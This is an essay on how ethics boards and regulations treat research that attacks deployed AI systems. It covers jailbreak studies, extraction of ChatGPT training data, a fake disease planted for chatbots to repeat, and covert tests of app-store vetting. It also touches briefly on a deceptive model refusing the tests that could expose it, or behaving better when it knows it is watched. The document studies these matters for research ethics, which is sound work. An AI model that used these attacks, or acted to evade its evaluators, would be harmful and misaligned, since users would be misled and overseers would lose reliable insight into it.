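# Ethics Review of Research That Attacks Deployed AI Systems

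## Attacks on deployed AI systems and the bodies that review research

University boards, conferences and companies review the ethics of studies in which researchers deliberately make an AI system misbehave. The researchers might get a chatbot to give instructions that its maker trained it to refuse, recite private details from its training data, or repeat a falsehood that they put online themselves. Security researchers have long attacked other software this way and reported the flaws they find, so that its makers can fix them before criminals use them. The AI industry calls this red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union.

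The law on ethics boards protects people whom researchers study. US rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A language model does not fit this definition, so on that reading many studies that attack AI systems already in public use fall outside the boards' remit. But these studies can affect customers who act on a system's answers, people whose words went into its training data, and employees who check what outsiders submit, none of whom agreed to take part.

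### What makes a system "deployed"

A deployed AI system is a model or product that the public or paying customers already use, and the provider is the company that runs it. The usual alternative to attacking a deployed system is to attack a private copy of a model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the hardware can then run this "open-weight" model alone, attack it, and delete it afterwards. Other people depend on a deployed system, and an attack on it runs on the provider's computers, where the provider's staff may see it. The researcher has also agreed to terms of service that may forbid the attack.

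Researchers treat live commercial systems differently from open-weight models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) sent malicious queries in bulk to open-weight models under strict access control, but only "at a very limited scale" to Grok, xAI's commercial chatbot, and cited a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, as legal support for the Grok queries. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) described its target as "a live, commercial platform with real users" and kept every experiment inside the researchers' own accounts.

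Some findings, however, cannot come from private copies or open-weight stand-ins, including those of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They first ran existing methods against gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI then offered through ChatGPT, and found almost no memorized training data. The model looked 50 times more private than any earlier one. A new attack then made it emit training data 150 times as often as the older methods had, but the same attack worked on no other production model they tried.

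Official definitions of red-teaming tend to describe something more controlled than an outsider's attack on a deployed system. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined it as structured testing, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI" (quoted by Feffer and colleagues). An outside academic with an ordinary account often has neither a controlled environment nor the developer's collaboration.

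### Four cases

Attack studies vary a great deal in who could come to harm, and four types of experiment mark out the range.

Jailbreaking is the mildest case. A researcher opens an account, sends the chatbot inputs designed to get past its refusals, and counts how often they work. Any dangerous text appears on the researcher's own screen. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) is an example. The team used its own accounts, targeted no real users and collected no personal data. One part of the project, the human rating of the model's answers, went to a review board because the raters had to read harmful material. The board approved it under a procedure comparable to the US "exempt" category for low-risk studies.

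Most of the risk in a jailbreak study arises once other people can read the method. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) lists stakeholders including the providers, their users, organizations that rely on language models for consequential work, and the researchers, who can find reading the outputs a psychological burden. The team did not publish its full database of successful attacks and shared it only with the affected providers.

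When researchers extract training data from a chatbot, the output itself is the problem. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in queries, and estimated that further querying could yield over ten times as much. Where such passages contain personal details, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a direct privacy risk to the people concerned. Those people have never dealt with the researchers and may never have used the chatbot. Nasr's team told OpenAI of the flaw on August 30, 2023, seven weeks after finding it, and allowed 90 days before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, helps prevent others from copying the attack, but the research team still holds the data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes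 later studies that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models, and another that extended this work to deployed systems.

In the planted-content case, the experiment takes place on the open web rather than in the researcher's own account. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in a few blog posts and in preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* dates the hoax to 2024. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she filled the preprints with warnings. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the methods section states that the whole paper is invented. Chatbots still offered the disease as a diagnosis, usually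 after ruling out more common conditions. A peer-reviewed article then cited the disease as real, and she thinks this made the models treat it as even better established.

Osmanovic Thunström says she consulted physicians and patients to keep the project as harmless as possible. But anyone who described sore eyes to a chatbot in those months could have received the false answer, and she had no practical way to find out who had. She also could not withdraw the disease on her own once another journal had printed it.

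*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, a 2020 study by Cheng, Wilson and colleagues at Clemson University, tested how well Amazon and Google vet third-party apps for their voice assistants. Over 15 months, the team submitted 234 apps to Amazon and 381 to Google, all of which violated content or privacy rules. Amazon certified all 234, and Google certified 148. Neither company disclosed whether humans took part in the vetting, so the team had to allow for employees hearing hate speech or sexual content. The researchers obtained approval from their university's review board, put a spoken warning before the riskier material, and removed the offending content once an app had passed. A few members of the public still enabled the apps, and the researchers concede that these users would have been at risk if the content had been removed late.

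Newer studies of add-ons for AI systems have taken other precautions. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) placed look-alike add-ons in public repositories after getting board approval, but anyone who downloaded one got the working functions of the original, and the team never shared the version carrying the attack. The apps built for *Confused ChatGPT* never entered the store. Each added precaution makes a study somewhat less realistic. For example, researchers who don't submit an app can't learn whether the provider's vetting would have caught it.

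Security specialists classify attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups attacks on generative AI by what they compromise: the availability of the service, the integrity of its outputs, privacy, or the safeguards against misuse. Attacks on the supply chain of data and models form a further group. A jailbreak belongs under misuse and extraction under privacy. Planted content compromises integrity and is a form of data poisoning, which means placing false or harmful material where an AI system will learn from it or look it up. A related technique, indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system then follows them. The taxonomy lists it under availability, integrity and privacy. The Clemson apps fit none of these groups well,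 because what failed was a company's vetting procedure. The scheme is useful to an engineer choosing defenses, but a review board needs to know who bears the harm. A jailbreak in a private account and a fake disease on the open web differ greatly in that respect, although both consist of feeding text to a chatbot.

### Who reviews research, and when

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people before it starts and can refuse permission. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that IRB approval is mandatory for all government-funded research on human subjects and that academic institutions generally require it for other human-subjects research. A board can bind researchers at its own institution, so a hobbyist who jailbreaks chatbots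 at home usually answers to no board. Boards' expertise is also limited. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) write in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that US boards often have the capacity to judge only the direct treatment of research subjects, and that computer security is not their main line of work.

Kohno and colleagues write that European universities may appeal to "good scientific practices" but often have no formal ethics review of research ideas and leave the decision to the researcher. Where ethics boards exist outside the US, review may be voluntary, or a particular funder may require it. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they had no ethics board to turn to and no money to pay an external one.

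The same study includes a count of security papers that mention a review board's approval. It covers 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Of the 116 that involved human subjects, 99 mentioned approval. Of the other 1,038, 52 did, or about 5%. Many of the 1,038 were mathematical or proposed defenses, and would have given a board little to review. But most attacks on AI systems would fall into this group, where researchers rarely go to a board.

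Conference ethics committees examine finished papers during peer review, when a reviewer has flagged a concern. Security conferences set them up partly in response to an outcry over a study in which researchers tried to slip flawed code into the Linux operating system without its developers' consent. Unlike a university board, a conference can review work by anyone who wants to publish there, whatever their country or employer. But its sanction is to reject the paper, and by then the chatbot has already repeated the false diagnosis. The review also depends on what researchers choose to write down. One reviewer told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that a committee cannot determine whether research was ethical, only whether the write-up addresses the issues.

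Companies can review their employees' work at any stage, but they have a say over outsiders' work only through terms of service and the courts. It is hard to know how much they review. One interviewee with industry experience called academia "overly cautious" and industry "dramatically under-cautious". Another got a board's opinion on an industry project only because university partners took it to their own board. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies, and found no common standard for what to report. Only three of the exercises led to specific examples of harmful behavior being published.

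### The Belmont and Menlo reports

American boards take their principles from *The Belmont Report*. A national commission, created by Congress in 1974, wrote the report in 1978 for what is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which published it for public comment in April 1979. The report cites Nazi doctors' experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left rural Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment had become generally available. The commission wrote partly for members of review boards, which already existed, and set out three principles: respect for persons, which calls for informed consent; beneficence, which calls for weighing risks against benefits; and justice, which calls for a fair choice of subjects. HHS revised and expanded its regulations based on the commission's work, and other federal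 departments later adopted the core of those regulations as the Common Rule.

The commission defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. That definition easily covers measuring how often attacks on a chatbot succeed, but such a study may have no human subjects.

Computer scientists ran into this gap long before chatbots, in studies of criminal software and of networks carrying millions of strangers' messages. With funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, a working group adapted the Belmont principles to their field in *The Menlo Report* (2012). Its lead authors, David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, first issued it in December 2011 and amended it the next August after public comment. It has four principles:

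- Respect for persons still means voluntary and informed participation, but it now extends to individuals who are "not targets of research yet are impacted". The patient with sore eyes is one of them.
- Beneficence requires a systematic weighing of harms and benefits for everyone with a stake, including users, providers and society at large.
- Justice concerns how burdens and benefits fall. Publishing a flaw can help criminals first, since they may exploit it faster than developers can repair it.
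- Respect for law and public interest is the addition to Belmont. Researchers should find out which laws, contracts and acceptable-use policies apply to them, be open about their methods, and answer for the consequences. A jailbreaker who has clicked through the terms of service runs into this one first.

The working group's larger departure from Belmont was to propose that review depend on whether an activity has "human-harming potential" instead of whether it involves human subjects. Under that test, the planted-content case plainly deserves scrutiny, whether or not the people who consult the chatbot legally count as human subjects. The group also warned that boards without enough technical expertise might wrongly exempt a risky project, and it made researchers responsible for pointing out the risks.

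Some of the advice in *The Menlo Report* doesn't fit attacks on AI well. When it isn't practical for a researcher to ask every user for consent, *The Menlo Report* allows that the network or platform provider might consent on the users' behalf. In the app-store case, the provider was itself being tested, so asking for its consent would have warned it and could have changed the result.

The principles are also non-binding, and the working group declined to recommend any enforcement mechanism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, objected that non-binding principles give individuals few rights and wanted the department held to existing privacy statutes (EPIC, 2012). The department has since marked the report as archived and has offered no replacement, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out. Three of the four leading security conferences referred authors to the report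 in their 2024 calls for papers, and 36 of that year's 1,154 papers cited it by name.

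## When an attack counts as research on human subjects

A US review board has authority over a study only if it is research and involves at least one human subject, as the Common Rule defines those terms. Nearly every published attack on a chatbot counts as research, but most don't involve a human subject. The reasons differ from attack to attack, and a small change in a study's design can change whether it does. The current text of both definitions is in section 46.102 of Title 45 of the federal regulations, available online in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

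### What makes a test "research"

The regulation defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation", with the aim of developing or contributing to "generalizable knowledge". A team that sends several hundred prompts and counts the refusals is investigating systematically, unlike a person who stumbles on a jailbreak and posts a screenshot. Osmanovic Thunström's blog posts and preprints are a less clear case, but they were a test, because she put them online to find out whether chatbots would repeat them. Under guidance from the Naval Postgraduate School, consulting experts while still working out the research question does not yet count as research.

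Whether the knowledge is generalizable depends on what the investigator wants it for. A provider that attacks its own chatbot only to repair it can argue that it just wants a better product. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advises HHS, considered a similar argument, that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the committee accepts this if the algorithm will only ever run on the original dataset. If the developer means to apply it more broadly, the committee wants the same oversight as for a new diagnostic test. By that reasoning, an academic who breaks one chatbot to learn about chatbots in general is doing research, and a provider that patches its own product probably isn't. SACHRP notes, however, that its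 recommendations do not represent the official views of HHS or its Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP).

The regulation also excludes some activities from its definition of research, two of which are relevant here. The first is journalism, biography and oral history that focus "directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". That wording fits a profile of a politician better than a magazine's test of six chatbots, though the rule would seldom apply to a magazine anyway. The second is authorized operational work in support of intelligence, defense or homeland security, so a military team could run the same attack as an academic without it counting as research under the regulation.

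### Who is a "human subject"

A living person is a human subject if an investigator's work meets either of two tests, called here the contact test and the private-data test. The contact test is met when the investigator gets information about the person "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses, studies or analyzes it. The private-data test is met when the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about the person, with or without contact. The contact test doesn't require the person to be identifiable, so people who fill in an anonymous survey about their own habits are subjects.

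The words "living individual" exclude the model and the company that runs it. They also exclude the dead, according to the University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* A chatbot may well have memorized details about people who have since died, but extracting a dead patient's history does not make that patient a human subject.

An ordinary jailbreak study does not meet the definition of research on human subjects, because the researcher types into a private account and the data consist of a model's answers. Teachers College, Columbia University tells its researchers that a use of AI involving neither a human nor a human's data may not need its review board's oversight, and such a study is a clear example of that use.

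The words **"about whom"** cause the most disagreement. Kearney's guide requires that the data concern the person rather than something "such as a product or service". The Naval Postgraduate School similarly holds that asking for opinions on topics other than individuals doesn't make a study human subjects research. Buffalo State reads the definition more broadly. It holds that information from interviews and questionnaires comes "from" individuals, so even harmless questions need review, if only the faster, expedited kind. A researcher who interviews a provider's engineers about why a safety filter failed would probably need no approval at Kearney but would need it at Buffalo State. The regulation doesn't define "about", and *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) calls for more precise guidance on it from OHRP.

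Whether the Clemson team's work with rule-breaking voice apps was research on human subjects depends on the reading. If employees vetted the apps, they were responding to material the researchers had sent them, which looks like interaction even though it went through a submission form. But Cheng and colleagues learned how well two companies enforce their own policies, so on Kearney's reading the vetters are not subjects. If the team had tried to find out whether individual vetters become more lenient late in a shift, the data would have been about the vetters, and the same 615 submissions would have been research on human subjects.

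For private data, SACHRP would drop the question of whether the information is "about" a person. The committee considers a researcher who collects photographs from websites to characterize human faces in general. It concludes that the regulation's wording was never meant to require deciding whether the photographs are "about" the people in them, and that adding this requirement would needlessly complicate decisions on exemptions. In an earlier version of the advice, which HHS posted in July 2022, the committee said more bluntly that people whose identifiable private information enters AI research "should be considered human subjects".

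This matters for extraction attacks, where a researcher might pull a stranger's medical details out of a chatbot only to measure memorization. On the "product or service" reading, the data are about the chatbot, but on SACHRP's reading, the stranger is a subject as soon as the details are private and identifiable. SACHRP's view seems to fit a privacy rule better, since exposure hurts the stranger just as much whatever the researcher was studying.

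The contact test requires the investigator to obtain information about people through interaction or intervention. Interaction means "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". Intervention is wider and includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Planting a fake disease on the open web, as Osmanovic Thunström did, arguably manipulates the environment of everyone who later asks a chatbot about sore eyes. But she collected chatbots' answers, not patients' reactions, so her experiment does not meet the test. It would have met the test if she had surveyed people who received the false diagnosis.

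That result is uncomfortable because a researcher who never checks on the people affected faces fewer requirements under the regulation than one who does. SACHRP met the same problem in cluster randomized trials, which assign whole groups, such as hospitals or villages, to one treatment or another. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) cites the committee's 2016 advice that people exposed to the intervention in such trials should count as subjects even if nobody collects data from them. A board that applied this advice to planted content would have to treat the chatbot's users as subjects, although the wording of the regulation doesn't require that.

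Reading the peer-reviewed article in which scientists cited the fake disease involves no contact with them, and nothing in a published article is private. Writing to ask them how the citation got there, in order to study how such mistakes happen, would be interaction.

Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place", or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public. The regulation gives a medical record as an example of the second kind. Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or can readily find out.

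### Memorized data and the meaning of "private"

The private-data test is the one an extraction attack can meet. Much of chatbots' training data was once on the web. A shop's phone number on its own homepage is not private under any reading of the test. A leaked and reposted patient file is harder to classify, because the patient gave the information to a doctor and never expected it to appear online.

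The regulation addresses the second example indirectly. It exempts secondary research, meaning research on information that already exists for some other purpose, if the identifiable private information is "publicly available". The wording implies that information can be both private and publicly available. The patient whose file was reposted is therefore a human subject, but the study is exempt.

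SACHRP is concerned that exempting such research can leave people unprotected from foreseeable harm. People now have to share formerly private information to take part in ordinary life online, so the committee warns against assuming that traditional definitions of public and private still apply there. It describes much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective".

Memorization adds a difficulty that the committee did not discuss. A person may delete a post after a company has scraped it, and the chatbot may then be one of the few places where the text survives. The regulation does not define "publicly available," so a board could decide either way, though it would be odd to apply the phrase to text that took a new kind of attack to recover.

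A study can also be exempt because of how the team records its data. The regulation exempts secondary research if the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the people concerned, doesn't contact them, and won't re-identify them. A team meets these conditions if it counts the email addresses a chatbot emits and then discards them. It doesn't meet them if it looks up the owners to check that the addresses are real, although it needs that check to tell memorized addresses from invented ones.

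The 2018 revision of the Common Rule added the word "generates", which broadens the definition of a human subject a little. SACHRP connects the change with the way combined datasets can identify a person whom none of them identifies alone. An attack that makes a chatbot infer a named person's illness from harmless posts would seem to generate private information. Chatbots also make things up, and the regulation doesn't settle whether a false diagnosis attached to a real name is private information about that person.

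### Leaked chats, provider staff and hired red-teamers

The rules are easier to apply when an attack exposes strangers' conversations. Suppose a researcher probing a chatbot finds a flaw that displays other customers' chats. If the researcher saves those chats for study, the customers are human subjects under the private-data test, because they typed for a specific purpose and expected privacy, and people often identify themselves in what they write. The "publicly available" exemption is a poor fit because accidental exposure doesn't make the chats public. If the researcher records only that the flaw exists and how it works, the exemption for unidentifiable records may apply, and the researcher needs little more than that to report the flaw.

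Provider staff are usually not research subjects. A jailbreak prompt may trip a filter, and an employee may then have to read it and may find it upsetting, but the researcher learns nothing about the employee, often not even that one was involved. If the researcher varies the prompts to see which ones moderators catch and how fast, the moderators become subjects because their behavior is the data, and the researcher is deceiving them. The regulation's exemption for brief, harmless behavioral experiments doesn't apply here, because it requires participants to agree beforehand and to know that the researcher may mislead them.

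SACHRP uses the term "non-subjects" for people in the employee's original position, meaning living individuals whom research exposes to risk but who don't meet the definition of a subject. The committee advises boards to look for such risks and reduce them when they are more than minimal, particularly where people don't know about the risk and can't protect themselves. Both the moderator and the chatbot user with sore eyes fit this description fairly well. But the advice concerns studies that a board is already reviewing because they have human subjects, so a board would never consider the non-subjects of a project that has no subjects. For research on data that identifies nobody, SACHRP leaves it to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to prevent group harms.

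Hired red-teamers and annotators do have contact with the researcher, who recruits them, gives them instructions and collects what they write. Whether they are subjects again depends on the phrase "about whom". When an annotator marks a chatbot's answer as harmful or harmless, the label is usually information about the chatbot. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* therefore advises boards not to "reflexively classify" all machine learning work with crowdworkers as human subjects research. It also warns researchers that the status can change as their questions change. For example, a team may start by counting successful attacks, but it begins to study the workers when it asks which kinds of people are best at attacking, or whose judgments of harm differ.

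Published datasets make this harder to police, because the researchers who study the workers may not be the ones who hired them. The paper proposes extending the contact test to any investigator who collects information through interaction and then "releases" it. The team that hired the workers would need approval if its dataset, even anonymized, could be used to study them, but later users of the public dataset would not, as long as they didn't try to re-identify anyone. This seems sensible for red-teaming, where attack prompts written by paid workers may interest psychologists as much as engineers.

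Even when red-teamers are subjects, their work may not fit the low-risk categories. A behavioral experiment is exempt only if the investigator has "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive ...". Someone who hires people to read hate speech or instructions for self-harm can't honestly claim that. The separate exemption for surveys and interviews has no such condition, so a study in which people only rate answers may qualify there, even if the raters read the same material.

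### The three outcomes

Researchers tend to write that a board "cleared" a project, which can mean three different things. A finding of *not human subjects research* puts the project outside the Common Rule, so the board has no further authority over it under that rule. An *exempt* study involves human subjects but fits one of eight categories that the regulation frees from most of its requirements. Some of these categories still require a limited review of how the team will protect identifiable data. *Approval with a waiver of consent* means that the study is fully under the board's authority, but the board has allowed the researcher to proceed without asking the subjects for consent.

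| Study | Likely outcome | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in the researcher's own account | Not human subjects research | The data are a model's answers |
| Extraction of memorized text | Not human subjects research, or exempt | Whether passages are private, and how the team records them |
| Planted content, recording only chatbots' answers | Not human subjects research | No data about the people misled |
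| Forbidden apps sent for vetting | Depends on the institution | Whether vetting decisions are "about" the vetters |
| Leaked chats, saved with names | Approval, perhaps with a waiver | The chats are private and identifiable |
| Secret test of how moderators behave | Approval with a waiver | The moderators' behavior is the data |
| Study of red-teamers' own views and skills | Exempt, or approval with consent | The data are about the workers |

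Whether a board approves a project or finds it outside the rule matters most after the study has started. Under an approval, researchers must report proposed changes to the board before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The institution must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", and the board can suspend the work after unexpected serious harm to subjects. None of this applies to a project that the board found to be outside the rule. Researchers running an approved study would have had to report an unanticipated problem like the peer-reviewed article that cited bixonimania as a real disease. Approval need not be slow, because one experienced reviewer can approve low-risk work on the government's list under the expedited procedure, though only the full board can reject it.

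For a waiver, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the board to find and document five things:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researcher could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information, the researcher could not practicably use the information in a form that identifies nobody.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
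5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The secret test of moderators could meet all five conditions. Telling them in advance would spoil the result, the prompts could resemble what they read every day, and the researcher could explain the study to them at the end. It is less clear that a study of leaked chats could qualify. SACHRP expects that most AI research on identifiable data would count as minimal risk, because the collection and use of data has become part of everyday life, and would "very likely" qualify for a waiver. The regulation defines minimal risk by comparison with the harm and discomfort that people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. SACHRP's argument works for shopping records but is much weaker for a conversation in which somebody told a chatbot about an affair or a suicide attempt. The third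 condition is also an obstacle, since a team can usually remove the names and still study the flaw.

If a board treated the readers of planted content as subjects, its decision would depend mostly on the first condition, minimal risk. An invented cause of sore eyes might meet it, but an invented drug dosage would not. The researcher could tell readers afterwards that the content was false only by publishing a correction, which the chatbots would also have to pick up.

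Under the regulation, even boards that do review a study should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This rule may exclude harm done by people who later copy a published jailbreak.

### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule applies to research on human subjects that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Federally funded research on human subjects falls under the rule even when it takes place abroad. The recipient doesn't have to be a university, since the rule's text in the eCFR defines an institution as "any public or private entity". An AI company that accepts a federal grant to study people must therefore follow the rule for that project. The rule usually doesn't cover red-teaming that a company, hobbyist or newspaper funds itself.

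University policies fill part of the gap, since they generally cover human subjects research regardless of who funds it. Universities can also interpret the definitions more broadly than the federal government requires. In August 2025, without waiting for a change in federal law, the University of Washington announced that it had revised its interpretation of "human subject" to include some studies in which AI could re-identify people from anonymized data. As a result, some projects that previously needed no review now do. The accompanying guidance covers only studies that medical school researchers lead and that enroll the university's patients or use its medical data, so it doesn't apply to a computer scientist who extracts memorized text from a public chatbot.

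The regulation gives federal agencies a similar freedom, which has received little attention in this field. The head of a federal department may require specific research activities, or whole classes of them, to follow some or all of the rule even if it would not otherwise cover them. A federal funder could use this power to make ethics board review a condition of grants for planted-content experiments, without a new law or a new definition of a human subject. The power does not extend to research that the government neither funds nor regulates.

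### Canada and Sweden

Canada's *Tri-Council Policy Statement* (2022), or TCPS 2, comes from the country's three federal research agencies. It defines participants as people whose data, or whose responses to the researcher's interventions, stimuli or questions, are relevant to answering the research question. The definition does not include the words "about whom". On a plain reading, an employee who vets a forbidden app is a participant, because the researcher is studying the employee's response to a stimulus. Under Kearney's guide, that response would only be data about a service. TCPS 2 does exclude people who only supply information about their organization as part of their job, so a spokesperson who answers questions about the vetting policy would not count. It also exempts research on public information from review where nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy.

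TCPS 2 also covers more researchers than the US rules do. A university that wants funding from the agencies must apply the policy to all research under its auspices, including projects the agencies don't fund. As in the United States, private companies and hobbyists are mostly not covered.

Sweden has a statute, the Ethical Review Act of 2003, and a national authority that decides on applications, whereas Kohno and colleagues describe a looser pattern in Europe. The Act covers research in Sweden regardless of who funds it. As amended in 2020, it required approval for research that processes sensitive personal data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, or data on criminal offenses. A researcher who knowingly skipped the review risked a fine or up to two years in prison.

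For extraction attacks this was much stricter than American law. A Swedish team that extracted named people's diagnoses from a chatbot would have needed approval, even if the diagnoses were already on the web. The Act's application to planted content is less clear, even though the best-known example comes from Gothenburg. The Act also covers methods that aim to affect a research subject physically or psychologically, or that carry an obvious risk of harming one. But it defines a research subject as a living person whom the research concerns, and Osmanovic Thunström's research concerned chatbots. So the person who asks about sore eyes may fall outside the Swedish definition, much as with the American one.

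### Could the model be the subject?

An AI system cannot be a human subject under present US law, and the Canadian and Swedish definitions also cover only human beings. Some people who work on AI safety nevertheless think experiments on AI systems may eventually need something like a review board to protect the systems themselves.

One informal proposal gives two reasons to borrow from the rules for human research. The first is that AI systems might be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, in which case some experiments could be bad for them. The proposal's examples include deceiving models, manipulating their internal states and tricking them into complying with harmful requests, the last of which is roughly what a jailbreak does. The second reason is that people may one day want to bargain with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, and a record of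 deceptive experiments would give those systems little reason to believe an offer.

Under the policy, researchers would seek some form of informed consent from a model. The developer might let each model refuse up to, say, 1% of the experiments it wants to run, or it could interview many copies of the model and cancel an experiment if too many objected. Researchers would monitor for signs of distress during an experiment and, where this took little effort, tell the model afterwards that the scenario was not real. They would also not lie to models about deals.

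The author doubts much of this and does not ask for immediate adoption. The author thinks current models are probably not moral patients, that heavy paperwork would damage safety research, and that a voluntary policy inside AI companies would be acceptable. The welfare at stake in experiments may also be small compared with that in everyday use. Consent is the hardest part to apply to models. A model that was secretly working against its developers would have a strong motive to refuse the tests that could expose it, and nobody could check the grounds it gave. A general ban on deception would defeat the purpose of many experiments, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

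Jailbreak research fits the scheme particularly badly because the researcher is trying to get past a refusal, and a policy of honoring every refusal would end the experiment at the first one.

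## What review boards have decided

University boards seldom publish their decisions. Outsiders usually learn of one from a sentence or two in a finished paper, and tend to learn the details only if somebody objected. Of the cases with a fuller record, only the Clemson study of voice assistants attacked a deployed AI system. The others involved open-source code, web browsers and email. Those boards still had to decide whether the people between a researcher and a machine count as research subjects, which is much the same question a board faces when it reviews an attack on a chatbot.

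### Clemson: approval for a secret test of vetting

The Clemson team that sent rule-breaking voice apps to Amazon and Google didn't know whether staff or software would vet them. It went to its board as if staff would. Cheng and colleagues sought a waiver of informed consent for any human testers and gave four reasons:

- They were not studying the behavior of any particular tester, and they had no names or contact details.
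- Testers who knew about the study might have behaved differently, so the team could not practicably run it without a waiver.
- Customers stood to benefit, and the risk to testers was minimal.
- The team had taken active steps to reduce that risk.

The reasons about practicability and minimal risk come almost directly from the federal conditions for a waiver. The reason about not studying any tester's behavior is odd, because a board that fully accepted it could have concluded that the testers weren't subjects and needed no waiver. None of the four reasons covers telling the testers afterwards, which the federal conditions require whenever appropriate, although the team did report its findings to both companies.

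The board approved the experiments and an online survey of 203 people about how they use voice assistants and how much they trust them. The survey was ordinary research on human subjects, so the team had a reason to go to the board whatever it thought about the testers. Similarly, *Beyond the Prompt*, the jailbreak study, needed a board's approval for its human raters. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that attack studies may reach a board mostly because they include a more conventional study.

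The team classed 29 policy requirements as high-risk because breaking them could involve malicious content or leak personal information. If the risk lay in the content, the app first announced that it "contains policy-violating content for testing" and told the listener how to stop it. The warning protected testers and any customers who came across the app, but it also made the violation easier to catch. Amazon still certified all 234 apps submitted to it, which looks worse given the warning. Google rejected 233 of 381, but this may slightly overstate how well it catches real violations, which don't come with a warning.

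Once an app passed certification, the team removed the offending content. It could do this quickly because a voice app's code runs on the developer's own server, and neither company vetted an app again after a change. Cheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as a weakness because a dishonest developer could use it to add harmful material after certification. The team left the now harmless apps in the store for a few days to track usage and deleted any data the apps had collected from users.

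The team compared a counter inside each app with the store's record of how many people had enabled it, and found that no customer had encountered the bad content. But this check could only detect harm after it had happened. Over 15 months, 382 apps were certified, and protecting customers depended on somebody noticing each certification promptly.

Both companies took the deception well. Amazon replied that it had added more certification checks and appreciated the work. Google removed a problematic app that the team had reported and paid a bug bounty, a reward for finding flaws. The team also shared its results with researchers at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

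### Minnesota: flawed patches for Linux

The Clemson paper came out in November 2020. That month, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tweeted the abstract of a study with a very similar design, and the study was received much worse.

Wu and Lu wanted to know whether an attacker could add a flaw unnoticed to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They used "hypocrite commits", small patches that appear to fix a minor problem but also introduce a bug that is hard to spot. They sent patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from two anonymous Gmail addresses. The program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted their paper, later reviewed all five patches. Three were buggy, and the developers accepted none of those, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs.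 The fourth was valid and went into the kernel. The researchers had sent the fifth, which was unrelated to the paper, from one of the addresses by accident.

The Linux case is the closest precedent for attacks on deployed AI, although Linux is not an AI system. The researchers secretly submitted bad code to a live system that many people depend on, to see whether its maintainers would stop it. A researcher who submits a forbidden app or plants a false document for a chatbot to find does much the same. The case is also unusually well documented. The public record includes what the researchers asked their board, when they asked, and what other people thought of the board's answer.

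Four reviewers rated the paper among the top 5% of submissions. One member of the program committee mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody took it up. After a tweet about the paper, several people complained that the study had experimented on human beings, and the conference's chairs told the researchers to clarify the matter with their review board. The researchers filed a form asking for a determination, the board found that the study was not human subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The committee later called its request a mistake, because a board should always make this determination before the experiment.

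In April 2021, an unrelated project by the same Minnesota group revived the controversy, and the whole program committee reopened the case. It read the board documents and concluded that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment. The committee was troubled by the deception, the failure to debrief the developers, and the risk of leaving bugs in critical code. Its members never agreed on whether the developers had been human subjects, but they agreed that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", a term from *The Menlo Report* for people whom research affects without studying them directly. They also believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm. The authors withdrew the paper before a planned vote on retracting it.

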